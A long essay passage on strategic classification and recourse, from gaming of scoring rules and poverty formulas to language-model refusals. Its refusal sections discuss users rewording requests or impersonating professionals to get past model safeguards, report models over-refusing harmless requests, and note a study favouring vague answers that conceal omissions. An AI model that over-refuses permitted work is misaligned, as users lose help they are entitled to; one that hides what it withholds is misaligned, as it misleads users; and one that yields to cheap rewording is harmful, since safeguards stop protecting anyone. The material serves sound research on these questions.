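The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all the characteristics it predicted. The measure is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| What participants knew | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the app was guessing | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| The whole formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |
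| Increase in error from disclosure | 23% | 11% |

The 2025 version of the study keeps the 2020 version's figure of 23% but revises the figure for adjusted rules from about 8% to 9.3%. The 2026 appendix restates the errors from which both current figures can be calculated. The 9.3% differs from the 11% in the table because it compares the disclosed adjusted rule with the secret standard rule. This comparison is the relevant one for a lender that now uses a secret standard rule and is considering both adjusting and publishing it. The estimates are imprecise; the 9.3% has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

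When people could see the formula, the adjusted rule's error was about 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For the income challenge alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

People who didn't know the formula often guessed wrongly. In the secret challenges, 61% of the estimated average changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, compared with about a quarter when participants could see the formula. Most of the individual estimates are too noisy to mean much, but the difference suggests that knowing what a rule predicts is not enough to game it. People may still have general ideas about what an algorithm rewards. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites a finding by Goergen and colleagues that people present themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assesses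 them.

The price of opacity was therefore negative for both rules, whereas Ghalme and colleagues found a positive price in their lending simulation. The results are compatible because the Kenyan payments changed gradually with behaviour, so a participant who misjudged the formula earned slightly less. In lending, a borrower who falls just short of a secret cutoff gets no loan.

One check in the 2026 appendix makes it less certain that disclosure increases error. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the comparison without participants whom the app had earlier paid to change one of the behaviours in the formula, since practice might have affected the results. When both rules were disclosed, the adjusted one still did better than the standard one, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. But the errors were higher when the rules were secret, at $4.41 and $5.12 respectively, so disclosure no longer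 appeared to increase error.

These figures for participants who weren't told the rule are hard to explain. If each participant's week counted equally, leaving out 189 of the 1,344 weeks could have raised the error from $3.78 to at most about $4.08. Either a few small groups have a large influence on the average or the table contains a mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an adjusted rule performs well when disclosed than of how much disclosure costs.

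### What the design leaves out

The stakes were small. Payouts averaged $3 to $4 a week, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, as the researchers intended, but far below the value of a mortgage or a job. Under the example formula, a participant would have to make 200 more calls to earn another dollar. People with more to gain would probably try harder. But a formula that uses three behaviours and comes with a calculator is much easier to game than a classifier with hundreds of inputs, so a real lender could lose either more or less from disclosure than the app did.

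Phone use was also a poor predictor of the characteristics the researchers most wanted to illustrate, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence. Paying everyone the same amount would therefore have raised the error of the income rule by only about 1%, so the rule had little accuracy to lose.

The researchers chose characteristics partly by whether the standard and adjusted rules for them differed enough, a criterion not in their preregistered plan. They acknowledge that this favours characteristics whose rules are sensitive to gaming. This selection made the comparison more informative, but it probably also made disclosure look more harmful, and adjustment more useful, than they would be for a typical rule.

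The experiment's most important limitation for recourse is that participants could not improve the traits they were judged on. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* notes that its model leaves out behaviour that causes the outcome. The experiment judged participants by fixed facts about them, and making ten more calls in a week doesn't raise the income someone has already reported, so every response to disclosure counted as gaming. The 23% excludes the benefit to a bank when advice makes an applicant a safer borrower, so we can't tell from it whether a lender would gain by giving recourse. The app also didn't reject anyone and then explain how to pass.

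### How people misread a rule they can see

Participants in Kenya sometimes changed their behavior in the wrong direction even when they had the formula and a calculator. In September 2024, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh ran an online experiment with 100 Americans to study how people misunderstand a rule.

Each participant advised an imaginary relative on how to spend ten hours preparing a college application. An AI system would predict whether the relative would get in, and an accurate bar chart showed how much weight the system gave to each part of the application. Some participants saw only a résumé and a cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or clearly unequal. Each hour spent on a part raised its score by 5 points for the first four hours, 2.5 points for the next four, and 1 point after that.

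| What the chart showed | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, most people spent too little time on the most important part. With two parts, the best plan was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but on average people spent about two hours too few on the résumé. With four parts, the best plan was eight hours on the interview, and people spent about four hours too few on it. Eighteen of them spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted.

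Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this with a pattern from research on gambling, in which people treat large probabilities as smaller than they are and small ones as larger. Suppose the résumé has a weight of 80% and the cover letter 20%, but an applicant reads the chart as 65% and 35%. The fifth hour on the résumé then seems to add 1.6 points to the total, less than the 1.75 that each of the first four hours on the cover letter seems to add. So she spends six hours on the résumé and four on the cover letter, and raises the total by 24 points instead of the possible 26.

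But the results don't show that people misread the weights, because someone who likes to divide time evenly would make much the same mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention this possibility for the LinkedIn profile. An even split was also correct whenever the weights were similar, so people could do well in those versions without thinking about the weights. Some participants instead put extra time into the résumé because its score started lower. The sample was small, and no real application depended on the answers.

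Whatever their cause, the mistakes tended to go in the same direction, unlike those in the noisy-response model, which average out to zero. If a bank publishes its weights, applicants as a group might therefore neglect the features that matter most.

The results also suggest that people may need recourse even when the rule is public. Advice to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter would have spared participants the calculation, though the study didn't test whether people would follow such advice.

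### When misreading helps the decision-maker

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that people's mistakes in gaming a rule can help or harm the decision-maker, depending on who makes them. As with a secret rule, a mistake that gets an applicant rejected helps the decision-maker if she is unqualified and harms it if she is qualified.

Suppose misreading the weights leads 20 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants to fall short at a bank where they would otherwise have passed. If the bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, and if all the qualified applicants would repay and all the unqualified ones default, the bank gives up $20,000 in earnings but avoids $40,000 in losses. If a default costs only as much as a repaid loan earns, the mistakes leave it $10,000 worse off. (The proposition that Ebrahimi and colleagues prove about this appears to have its two conditions swapped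 in print, but their explanation of the harmful case agrees with this example.)

A firm that knows about people's mistakes can still be hurt by them. In one simulation, the firm chose the best possible rule for people who misjudge weights, but did worse than it would have with people who understood the rule perfectly. The qualified applicants were better off for being biased, because the firm had changed its rule to suit them. In such a case, the firm has a reason to explain its rule more clearly, but the qualified applicants would be worse off if it succeeded.

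### Experiments on advice itself

Neither the Kenyan experiment nor the college task gave recourse to people whom a system had rejected. Some more recent studies mainly measure what people think of recourse or explanations. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) had members of the public compare possible routes to approval for invented loan applications. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people each rated 12 explanations of how different features would have changed a decision, including decisions about credit. They judged, for example, whether an explanation was satisfying, but they had no application of their own to improve. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 267 people, which tested how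 explanations and the chance to contest a fictional loan decision affected how fair people thought it was.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between hiring systems. The systems differed at random in their error rates, the explanations they gave and whether applicants could appeal, among other things. Human involvement mattered more to the job seekers than any procedural feature, such as an explanation or an appeal. The results also suggest that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake, not only because it corrects errors. If so, a rejected applicant may lose something when a company withholds an explanation, even if she could not have used it to get the job. But the systems were hypothetical, and what people say they prefer may differ from what they do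 after a real rejection.

No known preprint from 2025 or 2026 reports an experiment that gives recourse advice to some rejected people, withholds it from others and compares what the two groups do next. Such an experiment would need a task at which people can either improve or cheat, such as an exam they can pass by studying or by copying answers. The researchers could advise a random half of those who failed and let everyone try again, with a second, supervised exam to check who had learned the material. They would also need to let some of the advice reach other participants, because the case for withholding advice in *To Give or Not to Give?* depends on how many people would copy it.

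## Experiments with language models as advisers and as decision-makers

A rejected applicant whose bank tells her nothing can still ask a chatbot what to change. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested how good that advice would be. They used three OpenAI language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, without giving them access to the decision rule.

### Advice from models that have not seen the rule

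The study covered five settings: hiring, loans, passing the bar exam, earning a high income and qualifying for public assistance. In each, Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on existing records and drew 1,000 applicants from the data. They asked each language model how much effort every applicant should put into each feature, and told it to weigh the effort against the reward. The simulated applicants followed the advice exactly.

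The table compares the average rise in score with the rise for someone who knows the rule and makes the best response to it. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Best response to the known rule | GPT-4o's advice | GPT-4.1's advice | GPT-5's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| High income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Bar exam | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
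| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

In every setting except loans, the advice produced more than half of the gain available to someone who knew the rule. In a few cases it produced slightly more than the best response did, because the models sometimes recommended more effort than the extra score was worth. Their guesses were closest when the rule used few features that people could change. The bar exam rule used only two, college grades and the law school admission test, and GPT-4o divided effort between them almost exactly as the best response did.

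The advice also made applicants better qualified in these four settings, but in one of them, public assistance, all three models mainly told applicants to lower their incomes. Xie and colleagues count this as real improvement because income helps determine eligibility, though few agencies would want people to earn less in order to get help.

Loans were the exception because the classifier rewarded changes that a sensible adviser wouldn't guess. The best response consisted mostly of taking out more real estate loans, and even lowered the applicant's income a little. The language models mostly recommended less debt, more income and less use of available credit, which hardly moved the score. This advice made applicants very slightly worse borrowers if the bank's own classifier is the true standard. But if a more complex model is the standard, GPT-5's advice raised their qualification by 0.092,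 compared with 0.025 for the best response.

Xie and colleagues also compared the gains of different groups, such as older and younger applicants. In each of 15 comparisons, at least one of the three models produced a gap within 0.03 of the best response's gap. This is a lenient test, since a different model can pass each time. In one comparison for public assistance, the best response favoured one group by 0.104, while GPT-4o's advice favoured the other by 0.145.

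OpenAI has replaced these models with newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it began rolling out in July 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Newer models may give better advice, but the experiment is weak evidence for that because GPT-5, the newest of the three, did best in two settings and worst in the other three.

### What a secret rule still hides

If real applicants took such advice, a bank could no longer assume that people who don't know its rule won't change their features. In the cutoff example, a bank with a secret cutoff of 0.5 makes no errors as long as nobody changes their features. If every applicant asked a chatbot and its advice led them to aim for 0.55, the bank would misjudge 15% of applicants. If only a third did so, it would misjudge 5%. A bank that could publish a rule with a 5% error rate would then gain nothing from secrecy.

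The advisers in the experiment suggested which features to work on but didn't say where the cutoff was. A good adviser therefore removes uncertainty about which features count and leaves only uncertainty about the cutoff. In Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, uncertainty about the features can do more for accuracy than uncertainty about the cutoff. An applicant may learn that she should reduce her debt, but without recourse she wouldn't learn whether $3,000 would be enough.

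Secrecy therefore protects a rule best where the rule departs from common sense. If a bank's classifier relies on odd proxies, applicants are unlikely to find and fake them, but they may also follow sensible advice and still be rejected. If many applicants use the same chatbot, they will also tend to make the same mistakes. Xie and colleagues found that the models' advice varied more from person to person than the best response does, but it varied around a shared idea of what lenders want.

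### A refusal as a rejection

Language models also make decisions when they answer or refuse users' requests, and a refusal resembles the rejection of a loan application. The company that provides the model is the decision-maker, the user is the applicant, and the features are the wording of the request and anything the user says about herself. Recourse would be advice on what to change so that the model helps. This mapping is an interpretation, since Hardt and colleagues built their model of strategic classification for classifiers that evaluate people, not for conversations.

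The biggest difference from lending is how little effort it takes to reword a request or to claim to be a nurse or a security researcher. To prove such a claim, a real security researcher may need only an employer's letter and an identity check, while an impostor would have to forge both.

A provider can use Olckers and Walsh's calculation for banks to work out which guidance it would want its model to give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the people who send a certain request have a good use for the answer and 5% mean harm. Helping someone in the first group is worth 1, and helping someone in the second is worth −50. Answering everyone is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 per request, so the model should refuse.

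Now suppose the refusal comes with guidance that gets a share u of the well-meaning users to a full answer, and a share m of the harmful ones. The guidance is worth

0.95u − 2.5m

If the guidance consists of a wording that works, both groups can use it equally easily. Then u and m are both close to 1, and the guidance is worth −1.55, the same as answering everyone. The two are equivalent whatever the numbers are, because recommending a change to everyone amounts to accepting everyone when the change takes almost no effort. So either the model should have answered at once, or the provider will want it to withhold the wording.

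If the model advises users to apply for verified access, perhaps 60% of well-meaning users complete the process and 1% of harmful ones get through. That advice is then worth about 0.55 on average, and it stays worthwhile as long as fewer than about 23% of harmful users pass. The model can also give a narrower answer that leaves out the dangerous part. If that answer is worth 0.4 to a well-meaning user and loses only 2 with a harmful one, it is worth 0.28 on average.

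| Response | Average value per request |
|---|---|
| Full answer | −1.55 |
| Refusal with a wording that would work | −1.55 |
| Flat refusal | 0 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.28 |
| Refusal that points to verified access | 0.55 |
| Safe partial answer that points to verified access | 0.60 |

A provider with these interests would tell users what the model can safely do instead and how to prove who they are. It would also give the general reason for a refusal, such as the risk of helping someone build a weapon, because most users could guess it. It would withhold the exact detail that caused the refusal, because revealing that detail is nearly the same as revealing a wording that the model would accept, which anyone could copy if it leaked.

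OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells the model never to ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intention is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer, the model should usually assume the best and help. This rule fits the analysis here because a question about intent would reveal that the answer matters, and a harmful user could lie.

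Another rule fits less well. OpenAI wants the model to refuse to calculate the volume of a sphere for a user who says she is building a bomb, but to do the same calculation for someone who mentions a spherical bomb without planning to build one. The formula is taught in school, so refusing doesn't keep it from her. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. Refusals therefore have purposes besides preventing harm, and the values in the table don't include those purposes.

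### The written policy and the learned behaviour

All this assumes the provider knows which requests its model will refuse. A bank with a cutoff of 0.7 knows it will accept an applicant who scores 0.7. A company that trains a language model writes down what it wants and trains the model towards it, but users face whatever rule the model has learned.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec. OpenAI gives four reasons. Training may lag behind the latest version of the Spec, which usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to reach within three months. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, it can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers in training for reasons that make it behave wrongly elsewhere.

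Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. They wrote 596 test conversations covering 225 points in the document and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each answer from 1 to 7. Only a 6 or 7 counted as following the policy. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the tests are not weighted by importance or by how often such conversations occur. The tests also use simple, everyday requests, so the figures may overstate how well the models handle hard ones.

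Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, got a much worse result for the same model, GPT-4o. They split published policies into individual obligations and tested each with four requests, ranging from a direct question to one that put the model under pressure. GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strict obligations in OpenAI's document. Two of Anthropic's Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's document.

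These two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and models tend to follow these rules most reliably. Their main judge was also a Claude model. When two other models regraded the answers, the tested models kept the same ranking, but a single model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore strong, but its measured size depends heavily on the test.

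Even a model that had learned its policy perfectly would face cases the policy doesn't settle. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a user's freedom and someone else's safety. At least two models gave significantly different responses to more than 220,000 of them, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The paper traces many of these disagreements to problems in OpenAI's document. In such cases, even a user who had read the policy carefully would have to guess how a model would respond.

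Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, proposes that developers regularly report how closely their models follow their published policies. These reports would help users, but Chan warns that pressure to score well could lead developers to write vaguer policies or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. A vague policy is easier to follow but tells users less about what the model will refuse.

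### The same request can get different answers

A language model usually writes by drawing each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can answer a borderline request one time and refuse it the next. This makes it hard for users to learn the model's rule for refusing from experience. Suppose a model refuses a certain request half the time, whatever its wording. Half of the users who reword a refused request and try again will get an answer, and many will conclude that the new wording made the difference.

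Experiments often remove the randomness in a model's answers. Rhodes and Singer set their models to give the most likely answer, which makes results easier to repeat but shows the model's typical behaviour rather than what a user will get on a particular try. OpenAI's own test instead drew 20 answers from each model for every conversation. Rhodes and Singer also define a measure of whether a model keeps following a rule when someone rephrases a request, but they have not yet applied it.

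The random draw and the gap between policy and behaviour both limit the recourse a provider could offer. A model's statement that it would help with a narrower request is a prediction of its own behaviour and may be wrong. A provider could make such advice more reliable by having the system run the narrower request several times before suggesting it. Even then, the advice could stop being accurate the next time the provider retrained the model.

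### Refusals of harmless requests

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a small model that learned to refuse questions about blowing up a house and also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model had learned to react to the phrase "blow up" instead of the danger, much as a bank's classifier may react to the number of credit cards someone has.

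Kim and Kim suspected that the stock apology at the start of most refusals was partly to blame. They trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only how the training examples refused the harmful requests. Each refusal contained a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", an explanation of the danger, or both. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered new requests after training.

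| How the training examples turned down harmful requests | Harmless questions with risky words answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 5% |

Leaving out the stock refusal greatly reduced mistaken refusals. It also let through a few more harmful requests in this test, but not in a second test of direct requests, and there was no consistent increase across four tests with more adversarial requests.

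The stock phrase's repetition mattered more than its meaning. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" instead of an apology, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. When they used 15 different refusals instead of one, the model answered 55%. A fixed opening seems to help a model link a type of answer to particular words in the request.

To test this link directly, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. It answered questions with most other risky words about as often as before. But it answered fewer questions containing "money" whichever word the researchers chose, so not all of the effect was specific to the chosen word.

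In the lending models, the bank first decides and then chooses what to tell the applicant. In language models, the two choices aren't separate, because the same training examples teach a model both whom to refuse and how to phrase the refusal. Training a model to give specific reasons may also make it refuse fewer people it shouldn't refuse. But the evidence comes from small models trained on a few hundred safety examples, and the largest commercial models go through far more training.

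### When the stated reason is not the cause

An explanation helps a rejected user only if it identifies what led to the refusal. Kim and Kim looked at which part of a harmless question most affected how the model began its answer. They checked 153 questions by hand for the model trained on stock refusals with explanations. The most influential part was a risky word in 88 questions, something with little meaning in 48, and a part that conveyed what the user wanted in only 17. For the model trained on explanations alone, the part that conveyed what the user wanted was the most influential in 150 of the 153.

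The first model still gave reasons, telling the user with the balloon that it couldn't help with anything that might cause harm. She could believe this and promise to be careful, although the word "blow" may have caused the refusal. The measurement covers only the start of the answer in one small model, so it doesn't prove that larger models' explanations are equally unreliable.

Users of commercial systems may also be unable to see part of the rule. A company that builds a product on one of OpenAI's models can give the model its own instructions, and OpenAI notes that users may not know these exist. A refusal that looks like a safety decision may instead result from a shop's instruction to discuss only shoes. OpenAI also hides the model's written reasoning from users, though it sometimes shows a summary, partly because the reasoning may contain material that breaks the policy and partly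 for competitive reasons.

### How people react to different refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what kind of refusal people prefer. They had 480 people in the United States each rate eight answers. Participants picked topics from a list and saw a question with a harmless or harmful motive to imagine. For instance, someone asking how vaccines work might be a medical student or a person writing a speech full of false claims.

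Each participant saw four full answers and four kinds of refusal. One was a flat refusal, one included a reason, and one offered a safer alternative. The fourth, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, was a deliberately vague answer with no acknowledgment that anything had been left out. The table shows how each kind changed ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

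| Response | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.7 | −2.6 | +2.9 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.1 | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | −2.8 | −1.8 | +2.3 |
| Vague answer with no admission | −1.4 | −0.9 | +1.1 |

Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but only slightly more helpful. People disliked the vague answer least and rated it slightly more transparent than an honest refusal with a reason. The vague answer was designed to hide that it withheld something, so the transparency rating measures how open an answer seems.

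For the user, a vague answer is the most complete form of withholding, because she may think that nothing more is available. After a flat refusal, she at least knows to look elsewhere or ask how to qualify for more help. Zheng and colleagues recommend designing for partial compliance, but their results support it only as a way to keep users satisfied. The experiment didn't ask participants how they would feel if they learned that the chatbot had held something back.

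The same data give some support to the idea that partial answers can separate good uses from bad ones. After controlling for whether the chatbot treated each motive as it should, a vague answer lowered helpfulness by about 0.8 points for people imagining a harmless motive and 2.1 points for those imagining a harmful one. General information was often enough for harmless purposes.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that designers should focus on writing better refusals rather than detecting harmful intent, because the imagined motive had almost no direct effect on ratings. But the ratings measured how users felt about an answer, not whether it enabled harm. The questions were also mild (one asked about the benefits of a balanced diet), and people may accept a refusal more readily when the danger is obvious. Participants only imagined their motives, saw answers written in advance and couldn't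 reply, so the study doesn't show whether a refusal with a reason leads people to ask for something safer or to disguise the same request.

Zheng and colleagues tested nine existing models and found that they rarely gave the vague answers that participants preferred, using them less than other kinds of refusal. The systems that score answers during training often ranked these vague answers last.

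### What the laboratories promise

The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both favour more openness than participants in this experiment seemed to want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, though it doesn't fully apply to some specialized ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes its rule that Claude should be open with users about the fact that it isn't helping, but may withhold its reasons if that seems prudent.

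OpenAI's document puts more weight on what the model can offer instead. In one example, a user wants a pamphlet to recruit young people for the terrorist group ISIS. The model should decline, then offer to explain how such propaganda works and how communities can resist it. In another, a user wants a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. The model should write the advertisement without the exclusion and tell the user about the omission. Both are safe partial answers, and unlike the vague answers in the experiment, they make clear what is missing.

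Only some of the refusals in the examples include reasons. OpenAI also promises users of its own products transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, but it relies mainly on the published document to provide it. This helps a user who wants to know the general policy more than one who wants to know why the model refused her request. An update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

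Neither rule requires the model to tell a refused user what change would get her a full answer, which is what the calculation above would predict for wording. The policies go further than the calculation by calling for the model to be open about refusing, even when a vague answer would please users more.

### Verified access

For some users, the only useful recourse is a way to prove that they can be trusted with the full answer. People who defend computer systems, for example, often need the same information as attackers, so a safe partial answer may not help them much.

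OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak for this group. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two levels of access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It recommends starting with Blue for most defensive work, such as finding weaknesses in software. Both levels are for work that the system's owner has explicitly authorized.

A provider can publicize a programme that gives approved defenders more help without making it much easier to exploit. People who learn about it still have to get approved, and they can't share their approval with others as they could share the wording of a successful request. The provider can also withdraw approval from anyone who misuses it.

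The burden falls on well-meaning users who find it hard to prove what they do. A large company's security team can easily show that it has permission to test a system, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no employer to vouch for them. If only 20% of well-meaning users could complete the process, instead of the 60% in the earlier calculation, the programme would still be worth about 0.17 per request to the provider. The provider would therefore have reason to keep the programme, even though four in five well-meaning users would get nothing from it. A provider could reduce this burden by accepting other proof, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws, as long as impostors would find it equally hard to fake.

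## Deployed systems: gaming after disclosure and the explanations the law requires

Governments and lenders have scored people with formulas for decades, and some of these formulas became known while still in use. Records from these cases show how people responded when much more was at stake than the few dollars a week in the Kenyan experiment. The law already requires many decision-makers to explain a rejection, but they do not have to tell the applicant how to be accepted.

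### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring families from 0 (the poorest) to 100 to decide who should get social benefits, mainly subsidized health insurance. Interviewers went door to door asking about housing, utilities, schooling and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score. In towns and cities, families who scored 47 or less qualified for the insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers.

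Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, many more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. There was no clear gap before 1998.

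Camacho and Conover ruled out several innocent explanations. They worked through the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47, so the formula itself doesn't cause one. Colombia's 1999 recession would have made people poorer in general, but it wouldn't have produced a sudden drop at one particular score. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to separate household surveys, whose answers had no effect on benefits, and found no jump in the scores for 1993, 1997 or 2003.

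They also found that the score matched the answers in most records, which suggests that officials usually changed the answers and let the program calculate a lower score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same place and month. Of these, 97% fell below the cutoff, compared with about half of people in the 1993 survey.

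The motive was probably to win votes. The gap at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in the six months before an election. It was somewhat smaller in places with more newspaper readers or community organizations, though this evidence is weaker. Before they had the formula, many officials used the cruder method of holding more interviews ahead of elections, since people widely believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

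By a rough calculation, officials changed the scores of about three million people, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. Camacho and Conover put the cost at about 7% of the country's health and social security budget. They acknowledge that this was not necessarily all waste. If the formula had missed poor families, some of the false scores may have brought them help.

This is strong evidence against giving a formula to people who enter the data and gain from the result, but much weaker evidence against telling applicants how to qualify. Unlike an applicant, an official could change thousands of files with almost no effort, and the families didn't need to know the formula at all, so audits would have had to target the officials. Some families did cheat on their own, and there were stories of people hiding their belongings or borrowing children for the interview, but the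 stories don't show how common such cheating was.

Colombia started a second census in 2003 with new questions and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulated the new census too.

### What bunching can and cannot show

Bunching is an unusual concentration of people on the favourable side of a cutoff. It reveals manipulation because incomes, housing and family size vary gradually across a population, so without manipulation about as many people would score just below the cutoff as just above it.

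Suppose, with invented numbers, that each score near the cutoff would normally have about 1,000 families in a city. After officials learn the formula, 1,600 families score 47 and only 400 score 48. Officials have probably lowered about 600 scores, but an inspector cannot tell from the scores alone which ones. If the government withdrew insurance from all 1,600 families, about 1,000 whose scores had not been altered would lose it too.

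Looking for bunching can also miss manipulation. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 were so far below the cutoff that they added nothing to the jump at 47. If people know a rule only roughly, their scores will spread out around the cutoff. The smooth distribution of American credit scores that Jagadeesan and colleagues reported therefore doesn't prove that nobody games the scores.

The biggest limitation of bunching as evidence about recourse is that it looks the same whether people fake a change or make it. If a bank told rejected applicants to reach a score of 700 and many paid off debts until they did, their scores would gather at 700 just as cheaters' scores would. The bank would have to see who repaid to tell the two groups apart. Bunching also provides no information about honest people who could have qualified but never learned how.

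### A question about televisions

Most governments that score poverty in this way keep their formulas secret, but they can't hide the questions. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the questions alone change what people report or buy. The researchers worked with the Indonesian government on its 2015 census of poor households, which covered 25 million households and helped decide who would get benefits.

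The researchers randomly divided Indonesia's 34 provinces. In half of them, the census asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and in the others it asked how many rooms the house had. A second random choice determined whether the census asked about active mobile-phone SIM cards or about a modern toilet.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked households about all four. In the provinces where the census had asked about flat-screen televisions, 15% fewer households reported owning one, a fall of 1.7 percentage points on a base of about 11%. The other three questions had no detectable effect, and a year later the effect on televisions had disappeared.

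Sales data show that people were hiding televisions rather than going without them. Television sales would have had to drop by 61% to produce such a fall in ownership within six months, but they didn't drop at all. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the change was in what people reported.

The households were acting on a mistaken guess, since the government never used the television question in its formula and the later survey had no effect on anyone's benefits. The guess was still sensible. If the formula had used the question, many owners could have raised their chance of qualifying by about 12 percentage points by denying that they had a television, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for misreporting any of the other three items. A television is also easy to hide under a cloth, whereas an interviewer can count the rooms.

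So a secret formula doesn't prevent misreporting when people can see which facts the decision-maker collects. But people in Indonesia couldn't aim for a cutoff, because they didn't know where it was or how much a television counted. The experiment varied the questions but kept the formula secret throughout, so it can't show how much more people would have misreported if the government had published it. It also measured answers to a later survey, not the census, where people may have been more or less honest.

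### Secret credit formulas and general advice

Borrowers, similarly, usually know what kinds of information lenders collect and can easily find advice on how to look creditworthy. FICO, whose scores most American lenders use, tells the public that payment history makes up about 35% of a score and the amounts owed about 30%. But FICO doesn't publish its formula, and lenders seldom publish their cutoffs, so this advice, like a chatbot's, leaves a borrower unsure how much she has to change.

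SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, stores data on about 68 million people, and its scores can determine whether someone gets a loan or a phone contract. In early 2018, the German branch of the Open Knowledge Foundation and the research group AlgorithmWatch launched OpenSCHUFA to find out more about how the scoring works. They asked people to request their own SCHUFA records and donate them. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) reported that people sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests through the project but donated only about 3,000 records.

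The donated records showed that SCHUFA had no more than three pieces of information about almost a quarter of the donors but still gave them scores to two decimal places. It also kept several versions of the same score, so a person's result could depend on which version her bank had bought. Young men often got worse scores than others, and frequent moves seemed to affect the score.

But the project hadn't reconstructed the formula when it published these results. Because the donors were volunteers, they weren't typical of the population, and the organizers had planned to appeal to the groups they were missing. They gave up that plan because SCHUFA began giving people much less data after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, which made new donations unusable. Even without this setback, 3,000 records might not have been enough to reconstruct the formula.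 In the lending simulation by Ghalme and colleagues, borrowers who had each seen 4,096 examples still made costly mistakes about a rule with only six features.

The Open Knowledge Foundation also found that some people with no unpaid debts on record had bad scores, and concluded that the scoring procedure was broken. That doesn't follow, because people with no missed payments can still differ in how likely they are to miss one in future. To show that the scores were wrong, the project would have needed to know who later failed to pay, which the records didn't include.

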